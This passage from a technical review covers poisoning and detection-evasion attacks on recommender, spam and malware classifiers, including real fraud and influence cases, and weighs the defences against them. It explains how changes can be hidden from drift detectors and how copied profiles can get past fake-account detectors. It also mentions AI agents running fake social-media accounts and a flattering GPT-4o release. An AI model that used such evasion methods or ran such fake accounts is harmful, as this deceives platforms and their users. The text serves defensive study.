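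This drift is unusual because only the harmful class changes, and it changes in whatever direction the current classifier allows. An operator who deploys a different classifier will get different drift. The attackers also have a reason to avoid borderline items, because an operator may be monitoring those items. The MD3 detector, from earlier work by Sethi and Kantardzic, needs no labels and signals drift when more items than usual fall in the region where the classifier is uncertain.

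In one detection method, the operator divides the features between two models of similar quality. One model makes all the decisions, while the other stays hidden and only records its predictions. Attackers can learn to get past the first model by probing it, but they can't do the same with the hidden one. When an attack begins, the two models start to disagree, which raises an alarm. The system requests labels from an expert only after that alarm.

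In simulations on four datasets, including phishing pages and the mouse movements of people and bots, an attack began halfway through a stream of 20,000 items. The table gives the range of average accuracy over the whole stream.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of items labelled | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 69–74% | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| MD3 (uncertain items) | 69–74% | 0% | 0 of 4 |
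| Hidden second model | 85–97% | 2.5–5% | 4 of 4 |
| Error tracking with every label | 94–98% | 100% | 4 of 4 |

Over five successive attacks, the hidden model raised between five and seven alarms, so a few were false. It also becomes weaker over time if the operator redivides the features after attacks. Doing so raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points in the longer streams, but it moves some of the hidden features into the model that attackers can probe.

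A related paper, *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018), argues that a stricter classifier can make drift harder to detect. Suppose legitimate items have two features, both equal to 1, and harmful items have both equal to 0. If the classifier requires both features to be 1, a patient attacker learns to send items with two 1s, which look exactly like legitimate ones. If it requires only the first to be 1, the attack is easier, but many of the attacker's items will still have a 0 for the second feature, which reveals the attack. The argument is reasonable where attacks are certain to succeed eventually and the operator can repair the damage quickly, but it is less convincing where a single successful attack does serious harm.

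The hidden-model method also needs someone who can label the new items correctly. If the labels came from the attackers' own accounts, retraining would teach the model whatever the attackers wanted.

### Changes that raise no alarm

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes a two-window detector must miss. They use "drift" for any change in distribution. Suppose an item that arrives at time t comes from source A with probability f(t) and from source B otherwise. With unlimited data, the detector misses the change exactly when

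average of f over the first window = average of f over the second window

for every pair of windows that it compares. A better measure of distance doesn't help, because the two windows really do contain the same mixture.

If the data switch between sources A and B every 50 items, a detector that compares two adjacent windows of 100 items always compares identical mixtures, and so misses the switches. Each window contains 50 items from each source, wherever it starts. Items 21 to 120, for example, contain 30 from A, then 50 from B, then 20 more from A. Meanwhile, a model that retrained every 50 items would always learn about one source just before the data switched to the other.

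To stay hidden, the pattern must repeat at exactly the length of the window, and detectors with other types of window miss other patterns. Detectors that compare recent data with a fixed reference window from the start of the stream miss a pattern that repeats at the length of the recent window if its average matches that of the reference. Detectors that compare recent data with everything before it miss only changes within the initial reference period, and only if the data then stay at that period's average.

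Hinder and colleagues tested this on artificial streams of 1,000 items, with 500 runs for each combination of stream and detector. In each run they recorded the lowest p-value, which is the estimated chance of a difference at least as large as the one measured if nothing had changed. A detector normally raises an alarm when the p-value falls below 0.05 or 0.01. The table gives the range of lowest p-values in the middle 80 per cent of runs, and its first row is the case worked above.

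| Stream | Fixed reference, 100 items | Fixed reference, 150 items | Growing reference, from 100 | Growing reference, from 150 | Two sliding windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular alternation | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Irregular for 100 items, then steady | 0.31–0.59 | 0.31–0.54 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.00 |
| Irregular for 150 items, then steady | 0.00 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24–0.45 | 0.00 |
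| Irregular for 100 items, then alternating | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Irregular for 150 items, then alternating | 0.00 | 0.22–0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the 150-item reference reveals the alternation because it contains 100 items from A and 50 from B, while every recent window contains 50 of each. Each stream in the table triggered at least one of the five detectors.

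A second kind of window therefore helps, because a change must meet the escape conditions of both detectors to go unnoticed. Two sliding windows miss only patterns that repeat every 100 items, and a growing reference misses only changes that stop after the initial period. A pattern that repeats forever and also stops changing is constant, so in theory the combination misses no changes. The choice of the second window matters, though. Adding two sliding windows of 150 items instead would catch the alternation every 50 items, but an attacker could switch to alternating every 25, which gives equal mixtures in windows of both lengths.

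The theorem assumes unlimited data, but real detectors can miss small changes. Sliding windows of 101 items would in theory reveal the original alternation, but the mixtures in these windows would differ by only one item. Hinder and colleagues also mention that such hidden patterns might be numerically unstable, so an attacker who misjudged the window length could be caught.

Operators can use the same mathematics to ignore changes they expect. In data on water pressure in a pipe network, one-day windows picked up the difference between weekdays and weekends, while one-week windows mostly picked up a leak, which the operator wanted to find.

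An attacker can also exploit what the detector measures. Detectors that test each feature separately can miss a change in how features relate. Suppose half of a shop's orders come from new accounts and half arrive at night, with no connection between the two. If new accounts later place all of the night orders, neither share has changed, so these detectors will miss it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who make their transactions look like legitimate ones. The inputs then look much the same as before, but a transaction of a given kind is now more likely to be fraudulent, so P(y|x) has changed. The labels that would reveal this often arrive late, so poisoned examples can enter a round of retraining before anyone has the evidence to remove them.

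### Two tests on malware detectors

Malware classifiers face constant drift because both harmful and harmless software keep changing. Two studies from 2026 tested whether attackers can fool a classifier and evade drift detection at the same time. Both used numerical descriptions of programs from existing datasets and did not attack any live product.

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, slightly altered descriptions of malware and used six drift statistics to compare the classifier's outputs before and after. They tried six versions of the attack, some of which penalised straying from the original malware. Five of the statistics flagged nothing. The sixth, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), unexpectedly flagged only the three versions designed to keep MMD low. The least noticeable version penalised the plain distance from the original sample.

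The least noticeable attacks can hardly have fooled the classifier, so these results are less alarming than they look. One of the six statistics, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the outputs before and after the attack. The share of malware that passes as harmless therefore can't rise by more than this gap. The gap was 0.018 for the basic attack and 0.012 for the least noticeable one, so the share rose by at most 1.8 and 1.2 percentage points. For the versions that MMD flagged, the limit was between 4.5 and 8.7 percentage points. When Acharya and Zhang allowed larger alterations, more malware evaded the classifier, but the drift statistics rose too. The attacker also had full access to the classifier, which is unusual in practice.

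The second study, *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026), gave the attacker much less knowledge, with only 10 per cent of the original training data and no access to the defender's models. In most tests, an analyst inspected the 500 most unusual programs out of several thousand from a single month. To succeed, malware had to pass as harmless and stay out of those 500.

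Larger alterations generally worked better against the classifier alone. On one dataset, the success rate rose from about 78 per cent with small alterations to between 96 and 100 per cent with the largest. But larger alterations could make the attack less successful when the classifier was combined with a drift detector called CADE. CADE measures how far a program lies from the typical members of each class, and heavily altered malware looked unlike anything in its training data. A different detector, which measures distance from the boundary between the classes, was easier to fool in some settings, because malware that the classifier confidently accepted also looked normal by that measure.

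The defender also adds the most unusual programs to the next training set, and an attacker can exploit this by submitting harmless programs odd enough for the detector to select. The analyst correctly labels them harmless, but they still train the next classifier to associate some hidden feature with harmless software. In some tests, a hundred such programs were enough for nearly complete success against the classifier alone. But when Yang and colleagues included the drift detector, adding more poisoned programs sometimes reduced the attack's success. The detector's neural network has to reconstruct each poisoned program, and keeping many of them distinct moved them away from the typical harmless ones. Malware that shared their hidden feature moved with them and looked more suspicious.

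The experiment favoured the attacker in one respect, because every program added to the training set was poisoned. In practice, poisoned programs would compete with new and unusual programs from everyone else.

### How far this applies to recommenders

None of these studies tested a recommender, and some of the attacks wouldn't work on one. A false alarm helps an attacker mainly when retraining depends on the alarm. ByteDance's Monolith updates about once a minute regardless of the data, and companies that retrain daily or weekly also follow a fixed schedule. Their engineers mostly use a detector to decide when to investigate, so a false alarm would waste their time but not make the model lose what it learned from honest data.

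Obstruction seems to carry over better. When tastes change, fake profiles that keep showing the old preference would slow a recommender's adaptation, as the running average suggests, if they supply enough of the data about the relevant item or audience. Unlike malware detection, recommendation also has no expert who can settle what the correct label was. The hidden second model would therefore help much less. It might reveal that something odd was happening, but the recommender would still have to retrain on data that included the attacker's clicks.

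An attacker may not need careful timing to hide a change. If a shop receives a million purchases a day and a seller's 200 fake accounts each make one, the false purchases are 0.02 per cent of the total, and a detector that compares whole days is very unlikely to respond. The shop could run a separate detector for each product, but most products have few buyers. PSI gave frequent false alarms on batches smaller than 200, and a product with ten purchases a day would take 20 days to reach that size. With millions of products, even a low false-alarm rate would produce more alerts than anyone could check.

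The alternating patterns that Hinder and colleagues describe are probably the least useful to such a seller. They stay hidden only because the average doesn't change, and a seller who wants more recommendations has to raise the product's average. The patterns would suit someone who wants a model to be wrong at particular times of day. That person would have to know the detector's window length and control much of the data.

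Recommenders pose a further problem that the malware and network studies don't cover. Because of the feedback loop, a detector that compares clicks from before and after an update may be responding to the update itself. If engineers learn to expect an alarm after every release, they could mistake the effects of an attack begun the same day for those of the release.

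## What has been recorded on live platforms

Suppose fake accounts play a song 1,000 times. The song's play counter rises by 1,000. If a chart ranks songs by plays, the song may also move up. If the platform trains a recommender on listening histories, the plays may become training examples and change the model's parameters. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a platform might show suspicious plays on the counter but leave them out of the chart and the training data.

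Once engineers delete the fake plays, the counter is correct immediately and the chart is correct at its next refresh. A model trained on the fake plays stays wrong until it retrains without them, and even then its data will include plays by real people who found the song because of the fake ones.

Outsiders can see a platform's counters and rankings but not its training data or model parameters, and they can't reliably infer a change in the model from its recommendations. A recommender may use a video's like count as an input, so fake likes can raise the video's score without changing the model. The co-visitation tests on YouTube changed what the site recommended but could not show what had changed inside the system.

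### Places for sale on Twitter's trends list

From 2015, operators in Turkey sold places on Twitter's list of trending topics. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how an operator had many accounts post the client's keyword within a few minutes, padded with random Turkish words to get past the spam filter. One message read "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The accounts then deleted the messages, usually within ten minutes.

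Twitter refreshed its list of trends every five minutes without checking whether the messages behind them still existed. In 71 per cent of the 1,650 attacked trends the researchers timed, every message they could find had disappeared before the keyword reached the list, so users who clicked on the trend saw no sign of what had put it there.

The researchers uncovered the method by signing up a decoy account for a free-follower scheme, which took over the account and used it to post 563 times in six months. They then searched an archive that held 1 per cent of all tweets and recorded deletions, looking for bursts of similar messages. Between June 2015 and September 2019 they found 19,485 fake trends and 108,682 accounts that had promoted them. Almost half of a sample of 1,031 accounts seemed to belong to real people and to have been compromised by the operators.

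The attacks changed what people saw. Most attacked keywords entered the trends list in the top five, and they typically stayed for 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other top-ten trends. Over eleven weeks in the summer of 2019, they made up 47.5 per cent of Turkey's top five trends on an average day and 19.7 per cent of the top ten worldwide. That period may not be typical, because it began five days before a rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election. Over the full four years, attacked keywords made up 6.6 per cent of Turkey's top 50, which the researchers consider an underestimate.

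About a third of the fake trends in 2019 advertised illicit services, mainly betting sites, and about an eighth were political. The same groups of accounts promoted rival parties, which suggests that the operators worked for whoever paid.

The attacks produced a false ranking, but nothing in the evidence suggests that they changed a learned model. Twitter's published estimates of how many tweets discussed each trend may have been more accurate than its ranking. The median estimate was 18,000 for attacked trends and 27,000 for others, although the attacked trends had more undeleted messages in the archive. Elmas and colleagues suggest that Twitter may have removed bots from these estimates. If so, it did not remove them from the calculation that put trends on the list.

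Some fake trends later attracted real discussion. In September 2018 operators promoted a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out", and many people responded, mostly to object. Several academic studies then treated the hashtag as if the public had started it. Training a model on the surviving messages could lead to the same error, since those messages were genuine and the ones that started the trend were gone.

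Twitter acknowledged the attacks in July 2019 and said in June 2020 that it would pass the details to the relevant team. Elmas and colleagues reported in a later version of the paper that the attacks were still going on in February 2021.

### Songs that only bots played

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used fake plays to collect royalties. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Cooke (2026) writes in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had wanted closer to four years.

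Smith's music streaming fraud ran from 2017 to 2024 (Cowen, *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison*, 2026). He used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time to play AI-generated songs, and earned more than $8 million (Compton, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, 2026). In one month of 2023, the bots produced 80.9 million plays (WSOC TV, *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme*, 2026). If all 10,000 accounts were active, each averaged about 270 plays a day.

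According to the 2024 indictment, Smith spread those plays over many thousands of songs. Using them to make a few songs enormous hits would have attracted attention. If there were 200,000 songs, 80.9 million plays would be about 400 plays per song in a month, or 13 a day. This is almost the opposite of promoting a target item, because the fraud worked best if no real listener noticed the songs. Musicians lost money because platforms pay royalties from a shared pool, so each false play reduced what everyone else received.

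The case is therefore strong evidence of false counts but weak evidence of anything else. The bots' listening histories may have entered some platform's training data, but the effect on real listeners was probably small. If the bots played mostly Smith's songs, a recommender would learn to associate those songs with one another and recommend them mainly to the bots. Fake profiles in a bandwagon attack include hits to avoid this. Prosecutors had to prove that Smith obtained money by deception, not what any recommender had learned.

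Detection did not stop the payments. A music distributor flagged the plays as abuse in March 2018 and threatened in October to withdraw the songs, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). Smith called the warning "absolutely wrong and crazy" and continued for six years. Some platforms may have filtered the plays better than others. Spotify said after the indictment that its safeguards had limited Smith's royalties from its service to about $60,000.

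### What pushed a candidate's videos on TikTok

The Romanian case is the most important one for recommenders, and the least settled. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok. Romanian authorities sent the European Commission classified documents alleging massive disinformation campaigns on the platform, aided by networks of bots. In December, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the result. Intelligence documents that Romania declassified that month described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote.

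The Commission opened proceedings later in December under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. It is examining whether TikTok did enough to limit risks to the election, including manipulation of its recommender. TikTok could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. According to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026), the investigation was still open on 8 October 2026, when a Commission spokesman said the Commission was asking TikTok for a large amount of evidence and might also use evidence from other elections. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* sets out a separate preliminary finding against TikTok's recommender, which concerns the "rabbit hole" effect rather than the election.

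TikTok said in an April 2025 report that it had removed six covert influence networks targeting Romanian users during 2024, according to DailyBusiness.ro. That number doesn't show how many people saw the networks' material, or whether TikTok removed them before they had much effect.

Georgescu's videos could have spread in at least three ways. Fake likes and comments could have raised counts that the recommender uses as inputs. Fake viewing could have entered the training data and, if TikTok uses a system like ByteDance's Monolith, changed the model within minutes. Or paid influencers and real supporters could have attracted enough genuine viewers without help from bots. These could have happened together, and no one could tell them apart from rising view counts alone. The public evidence that a coordinated campaign existed is much stronger than the evidence that it altered a model.

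### Fake users run by AI agents

In 2026, a New York Times investigation reported that groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts, according to a summary in The Jerusalem Post, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*. The agents, built on Chinese open-source models, opened accounts on services including Instagram, X and TikTok and posted false information about politics. US officials described this as one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

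One of the two firms was IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv. The investigation found that it used about 1,000 accounts to manipulate discussion before the Israeli elections, with posts both for and against the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and calls the work defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, which Sellek said was not very successful. Sellek had a reason to play down the effect, though the 90 per cent failure rate suggests that buying accounts in bulk is unreliable.

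Large totals can also exaggerate a campaign. In August 2026 X said it had found a Chinese network of 200,000 bot accounts, but only about 200 of them posted content against AI, as TechRadar reported in *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Using the larger figure for the anti-AI campaign would overstate its size about a thousandfold.

These cases show that agents can run accounts, but they provide very little evidence about recommenders. The boosted engagement may have raised a few posts in people's feeds, but the investigators did not measure this or look for changes in a model. The more worrying possibility is that agents could make it easier to fake the viewing histories that an attack such as AlignPoison needs, by acting them out while also browsing, pausing and commenting like ordinary users. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told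 The New York Times that agents can blend in and look more human.

### Why successes are harder to count than attempts

The large figures that platforms publish on manipulation mostly count what they removed. *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* (Antipov, 2026) reports that TikTok bans about a million bots a day and removes billions of fake likes, but publishes almost no precise data on the effects of influence operations. A million bans could mean that a million bots changed people's feeds or that TikTok caught them all as they signed up. A rise in the figure could mean more attacks or better detection.

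The Twitter study comes closer to a real rate, but has gaps of its own. Elmas and colleagues estimated that 94.8 per cent of attacks got their keyword onto the list, and warned that they might have missed attacks with few bots. Their method needed at least four deleted messages in a 1 per cent sample, which makes small attacks nearly invisible:

| Messages in the attack | Expected in the sample | Chance that at least four appear |
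|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2% |
| 400 | 4 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

The true success rate could be much lower, because the researchers would have noticed only about 20 out of every 1,000 failed attacks with 100 messages each. There could also be more fake trends than they found, because their method recognised only one style of attack. They found no convincing examples outside Turkey, which may mean that the attack was local or that operators elsewhere used a different method.

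Successful attacks are probably harder to detect on a recommender than on a trends list. Everyone in a country could see the same trends list, and Twitter let researchers download it every five minutes. A recommender shows each person something different, so no outsider can see the whole result. As real people click on the promoted item, the fake clicks also become a smaller share of its history, and the item looks more like an ordinary hit.

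The known cases were also discovered for unusual reasons. Smith left a trail of payments, a court annulled the Romanian election, and the Turkish operators used easily recognised nonsense messages. Nobody has a comparable reason to investigate why a shop recommends one kettle slightly too often. The shop might find the cause in its logs, but publishing it would be embarrassing and would help future attackers.

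Manipulation of counts and rankings is probably common, at least where it is profitable. The public cases, including Tay and Gmail, are not enough to estimate how often attackers change a learned recommender.

### What would show that a model had changed

A platform could answer the question by retraining its model with and without the fake accounts' data. It would also need to score the target with the false likes included in its counters and again with them removed, because an unaltered model can respond to false counts. These invented figures give the share of real users who would see a promoted video:

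| | Counters include false likes | Counters corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with fake accounts | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Model trained without them | 3.5% | 2.0% |

Here the false counts add 1.5 percentage points and the poisoned training data add 2.5. Engineers would have to repeat each training run several times, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

The comparison would miss part of the damage. If the fake accounts led real people to click, those clicks would remain in both sets of training data. To include this effect, the platform would have to go back to a model saved before the attack and estimate what real users would have clicked on without the attack. It could check that estimate against a small random group of users whose recommendations came from a model never trained on data from suspicious accounts, but it would have to set up the group before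 the attack began.

The timing of any drop in a video's exposure is easier to check and can suggest how the fake likes worked. If exposure falls as soon as the platform deletes the likes, they probably acted through the counters. If it falls only after the model retrains without the fake accounts, the training data are a more likely cause. If it doesn't fall at all, people may like the video, or enough of them may have clicked on it during the attack to sustain its exposure.

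All of this requires records that a platform may not keep: saved versions of the model, the log of what each version trained on, the filters applied to that log, and how each viewer reached the item. In December 2024 the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve internal documents on the design of its recommender and how it deals with coordinated manipulation. Design documents could show whether fake views were able to reach the training data. Investigators would also need the models and logs from the weeks before the vote to find out whether fake views changed what Romanians saw.

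## Defences and what they cost

An operator can keep false data out of the training set, limit its influence during training, test each new model before release, or repair the model afterwards. These defences treat unusual data as suspect, but honest users sometimes produce unusual data too.

### Limiting what one account can contribute

The simplest defence is a cap on each account's share of the training data. Bursztein advises operators to prevent a few users or internet addresses from supplying a large fraction of the data. The operator can set a fixed maximum or give each further example from the same account less weight.

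Suppose an account's first "not spam" report counts as 1, its second as 1/2, its third as 1/3 and so on. A hundred reports from one account count as about 5.2. A spammer who sends 100 reports per account then needs about 1,900 accounts, instead of 100, to match the effect of 10,000 full-weight reports.

Rate limits, which restrict how often an account or address can act, make attacks more expensive, but they also increase demand for fake accounts. Bursztein writes that they are a major reason for the busy black market in accounts and addresses. Account checks, such as requiring a phone number, raise the price further, but they don't stop an attacker who takes over real people's accounts, as the operators who sold places on Twitter's trends list apparently did.

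Caps also do little against an attacker who spreads activity across many accounts. If the seller's 200 accounts each buy a product once, none of them would reach a reasonable limit.

A cap on how many plays count per person would also discard data from some honest users. Suppose 50 enthusiasts each play a rare kind of folk music 1,000 times, while 50,000 people each play a pop song once. Both produce 50,000 plays. If the operator counts at most 100 plays per person, the folk music loses 90 per cent of its data and the pop song loses none. The cap therefore skews the training data towards popular items, and some attackers exploit that skew.

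Bursztein also recommends giving attackers as little feedback as possible and delaying what they do get. A spam filter can hide its scores, but a recommender has to show its recommendations to anyone with an account, so it can follow this advice only in part.

### Finding fake profiles

Many defences try to identify fake accounts before training. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) surveys detectors that learn from labelled examples of real and fake users, look for suspicious clusters, or score how likely each account is to be malicious.

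*RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) compared six detectors against five attacks in simulation. The table gives the range across the attacks. The last row leaves out the random attack because the published figures for it contradict each other.

| Detector | Labels it needs | Fake users found | Real users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDetector | Many | 90–91% | 5–6% |
| CoDetector | Many | 84–86% | 12–14% |
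| DegreeSAD | Many | 63% | 16% |
| SemiSAD | A few | 0% | 0% |
| PCASelectUser | None | 0–6% | 1–2% |
| FAP | None | 18–97% | 0–34% |

The detectors trained on many labelled examples were the most consistent, but operators rarely have many correctly labelled examples of the latest fake accounts. False alarms are also a bigger problem than they look. Judging by the published figures, about two in five accounts in BayesDetector's test were fake. If only 1 per cent of a service's million users were fake, a detector with the same error rates would find about 9,000 fake accounts but also flag about 55,000 real ones.

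*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a newer detector, does far better. It first picks out users who closely resemble another user or who mostly choose unpopular items. A language model then reads the titles and descriptions of the items in each suspect's history and judges whether a real person would plausibly have chosen them. The researchers trained a small model for this task, penalising it more for missing a fake user than for labelling a real user as fake.

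One detector was tested against six simulated attacks on film, news and clothing data, with fake users equal to 1 per cent of the real ones. On average, it found between 99.4 and 100 per cent of the fake users and wrongly flagged between 0.07 and 0.51 per cent of the real ones. It also found at least 96.7 per cent of the fake users from two attacks that were not in its training data. An older detector wrongly flagged 44 per cent of the real users in the news data.

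Even a false positive rate of 0.51 per cent would flag about two million real users on a service the size of Kuaishou. If only 0.1 per cent of accounts were fake, about five out of six flagged accounts would be real.

The unseen attacks are a useful test, but their designers were not trying to evade this detector. An attacker trying to evade it could copy a real person's history, which would look coherent to a language model because a real person chose the items.

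*Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) tested this kind of copying. Each fake profile contained the items and ratings of one real user, the donor, plus one to three target items. The detectors used LightGCN's embeddings. The researchers measured them by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

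| Data and attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MovieLens, generated profiles | 0.94–1.00 |
| MovieLens, copied profiles | 0.48–0.51 |
| Amazon musical instruments, copied profiles | about 0.81 |
| CiaoDVD (film ratings), copied profiles | about 0.85 |

The detectors' outputs gave little indication that they had failed on MovieLens. Their predicted probabilities differed from the true frequencies by less than 1 percentage point on average for simple generated profiles, but by 37 points for copied profiles.

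Swarup and colleagues also prove that this failure can be unavoidable. If two profiles differ only in something the embedding omits, they get the same embedding, and no detector that uses only embeddings can tell them apart. LightGCN uses only which items users rated, not the scores they gave. A copied profile's embedding is therefore almost identical to its donor's, and a more sophisticated detector using the same embeddings would not help.

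The raw data still reveal the copying. For each profile, the researchers found the other profile with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items the two share divided by the number of items in either. If a fake profile copies 165 films and replaces three of them with targets, it shares 162 of 168 films with its donor, a similarity of 0.96. Two real people are unlikely to match so closely. This check alone reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, including on MovieLens. But its average precision was only 0.50 to 0.57, so roughly half of the accounts it flagged would be real.

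An attacker who knew about the check could take half of a profile from one donor and half from another. If the donors had no films in common, the similarity to each would fall to about 0.33. But the mixed history might look less coherent to a detector like SemanticShield, so the two checks could complement each other.

Detection rates depend heavily on which attack a study uses. FAP, the detector in the last row of the first table, caught 97 per cent of the fake users in one older attack, but Zhang and colleagues found that it caught almost none of those from AlignPoison.

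A detector can help even if it catches few fake accounts, because attackers may have to weaken their attacks to avoid it. Mao and colleagues found some evidence of this for IndirectAD, which promotes a target through a second item. At the larger of their two attack sizes, the attack worked best when every fake profile contained both items, but this also made them easier for a simple statistical detector to find.

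### Limiting the harm during training

Some false data will get past the checks on accounts, but an operator can test how each item affects the model without determining who sent it. Nelson and colleagues proposed such a test, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), alongside their attacks on the spam filter SpamBayes.

To test a message, RONI trains one small filter on 20 trusted messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one. It compares their accuracy on 50 other trusted messages, repeats this five times with different samples, and rejects the new message if it does too much harm on average. In a small experiment, every message from the dictionary attacks caused the filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more good messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam messages. A threshold between those values caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones.

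RONI could not detect the focused attack, which aims to block one expected email. The trusted messages don't include that email, so the damage doesn't show up in the test. A recommender would have the same problem with a fake profile that promotes one obscure product.

The test also takes a lot of compute, because it needs several small training runs for every new item. That may be practical for one organisation's mail but not for billions of clicks. An operator could test batches of data or whole accounts instead, though an attacker could then hide a few harmful items among many useful ones.

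RONI also depends on the trusted data still being right. Early in the pandemic, training a search engine on clicks from people who searched for "coronavirus" to find pages about the new disease would have made it less accurate on a test set from the previous year. RONI would therefore have rejected the clicks that were most useful for updating the search engine.

A gentler defence limits an item's influence instead of rejecting it. The running average from the earlier section moves 1 per cent of the way towards each new item. Suppose the operator treats any item more than 1 away from the average as if it were exactly 1 away. This works as well as rejecting distant items when an attacker supplies a small share of the items, but the two methods respond very differently when honest users change.

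| Honest items change from 0 to | Items until the average is halfway, no defence | Limited influence | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 100 | Never |
| 10 | 69 | 500 | Never |

Statisticians call methods like this robust estimation. The median is another example. If ten real users give a product 2 stars and five fake ones give it 5, the mean rises from 2 to 3, but the median stays at 2. The protection ends when fake ratings outnumber real ones, which takes only a few fakes on an obscure product.

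An honest minority can also have no effect on a robust estimate. Suppose 60 people give a film 2 stars, and 40 people who speak the film's language give it 5. The median is 2, the same as it would be without those 40 ratings. A recommender that learns each group's tastes separately would partly avoid this, but it would have less data on each group, so an attacker would need fewer accounts to influence one.

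Robust training in recommenders is usually more complex. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe methods that learn how much to trust each training example, train several models that correct one another, or add information such as text and images. Korycki and Krawczyk's drift detector also reduces the influence of extreme items. But the general approach does not guarantee protection, since two robust methods of combining updates failed to stop PipAttack.

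Nelson and colleagues tried a different remedy for SpamBayes. They left the poisoned scores alone and recalculated the thresholds that separate good mail from spam. The filter then never classified good mail as spam, even under heavy attack. But it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up just 1 per cent of the training set, so users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

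### Checks before release

Google's advice, as Bursztein gives it, includes a "golden dataset", a curated collection of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must handle correctly before release. Trusted people should label this dataset. If the labels came from the user feedback that trains the model, the same attacker could corrupt both the training data and the test.

A golden dataset works better for a spam filter than for a shop. If the shop has five million products and the dataset tests 10,000 of them at random, the chance that it includes a particular seller's product is 1 in 500. The dataset also needs regular updates, or it will block models that have correctly learned something new.

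Bursztein's second recommendation is to compare the new classifier with the previous one. In a dark launch, the operator runs the new model on live traffic without showing users its output, then counts how often the two models disagree. This can reveal an attack on an item that nobody thought to test. Slow poisoning could still go undetected. If engineers investigate only when more than 1 per cent of decisions change, an attacker who changes 0.9 per cent a day could in principle alter about a quarter of them in a month. Also comparing the new model with last month's would catch this, but a month of legitimate change might exceed the threshold too.

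In a staged release, the operator gives the new model to a small share of users first and measures how they respond. This limits the damage from a bad model if the operator measures the right thing. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o passed such a test because the users who tried it liked it.

Staged release also takes time. Cursor fits automated tests into its training cycle, but ByteDance's Monolith updates too often to leave time to observe a trial group. A system that updates this often has to rely on automatic checks or fully test only its less frequent updates.

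### Monitoring, rollback and removal

After release, an operator can monitor how the model treats particular items and groups of users, since an average over everyone hides small attacks. Investigating every change in a catalogue of millions isn't practical, so a shop could have staff inspect the 100 products whose exposure rose most in a week without an obvious cause, such as a sale. Some of those products would have become popular legitimately, but one person could check all 100 in a day or two.

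To repair a model, an operator needs the same records as an investigator, including saved models, training logs, and a record of which account produced each training example and when it arrived. Bursztein also advises operators to prepare a way to delay or halt processing while engineers fix a classifier, and to decide in advance whom to call.

Suppose an attack using fake accounts begins on 1 March and the operator discovers it on 20 March. The quickest repair is to roll back to the model from the end of February, but that discards almost three weeks of learning from honest users. For a news recommender, the old model may be worse than the poisoned one. Retraining on archived data with the fake accounts' data removed keeps the honest data but takes longer. If the operator keeps no archive, rollback may be the only choice.

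Whichever method the operator uses, they must also leave the fake data out when training later versions. Records of how each person reached an item also let engineers give less weight to real clicks that the fake accounts caused, but this discounts some people who really liked the item.

Engineers may also be able to remove the effect of known fake data without full retraining. They can use the same influence formula as an attacker to estimate a fake rating's effect and subtract it, but the estimate becomes less reliable when they remove many ratings at once.

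### Limiting an attack by its timing

Most mathematical guarantees against poisoning limit how many false items an attacker can add. On an open platform this is a weak assumption, because an attacker who needs more items can create more accounts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, proposed limits based on time, using two measures:

earliness = time when data collection ends − time of the first poisoned item + 1

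duration = time of the last poisoned item − time of the first poisoned item + 1

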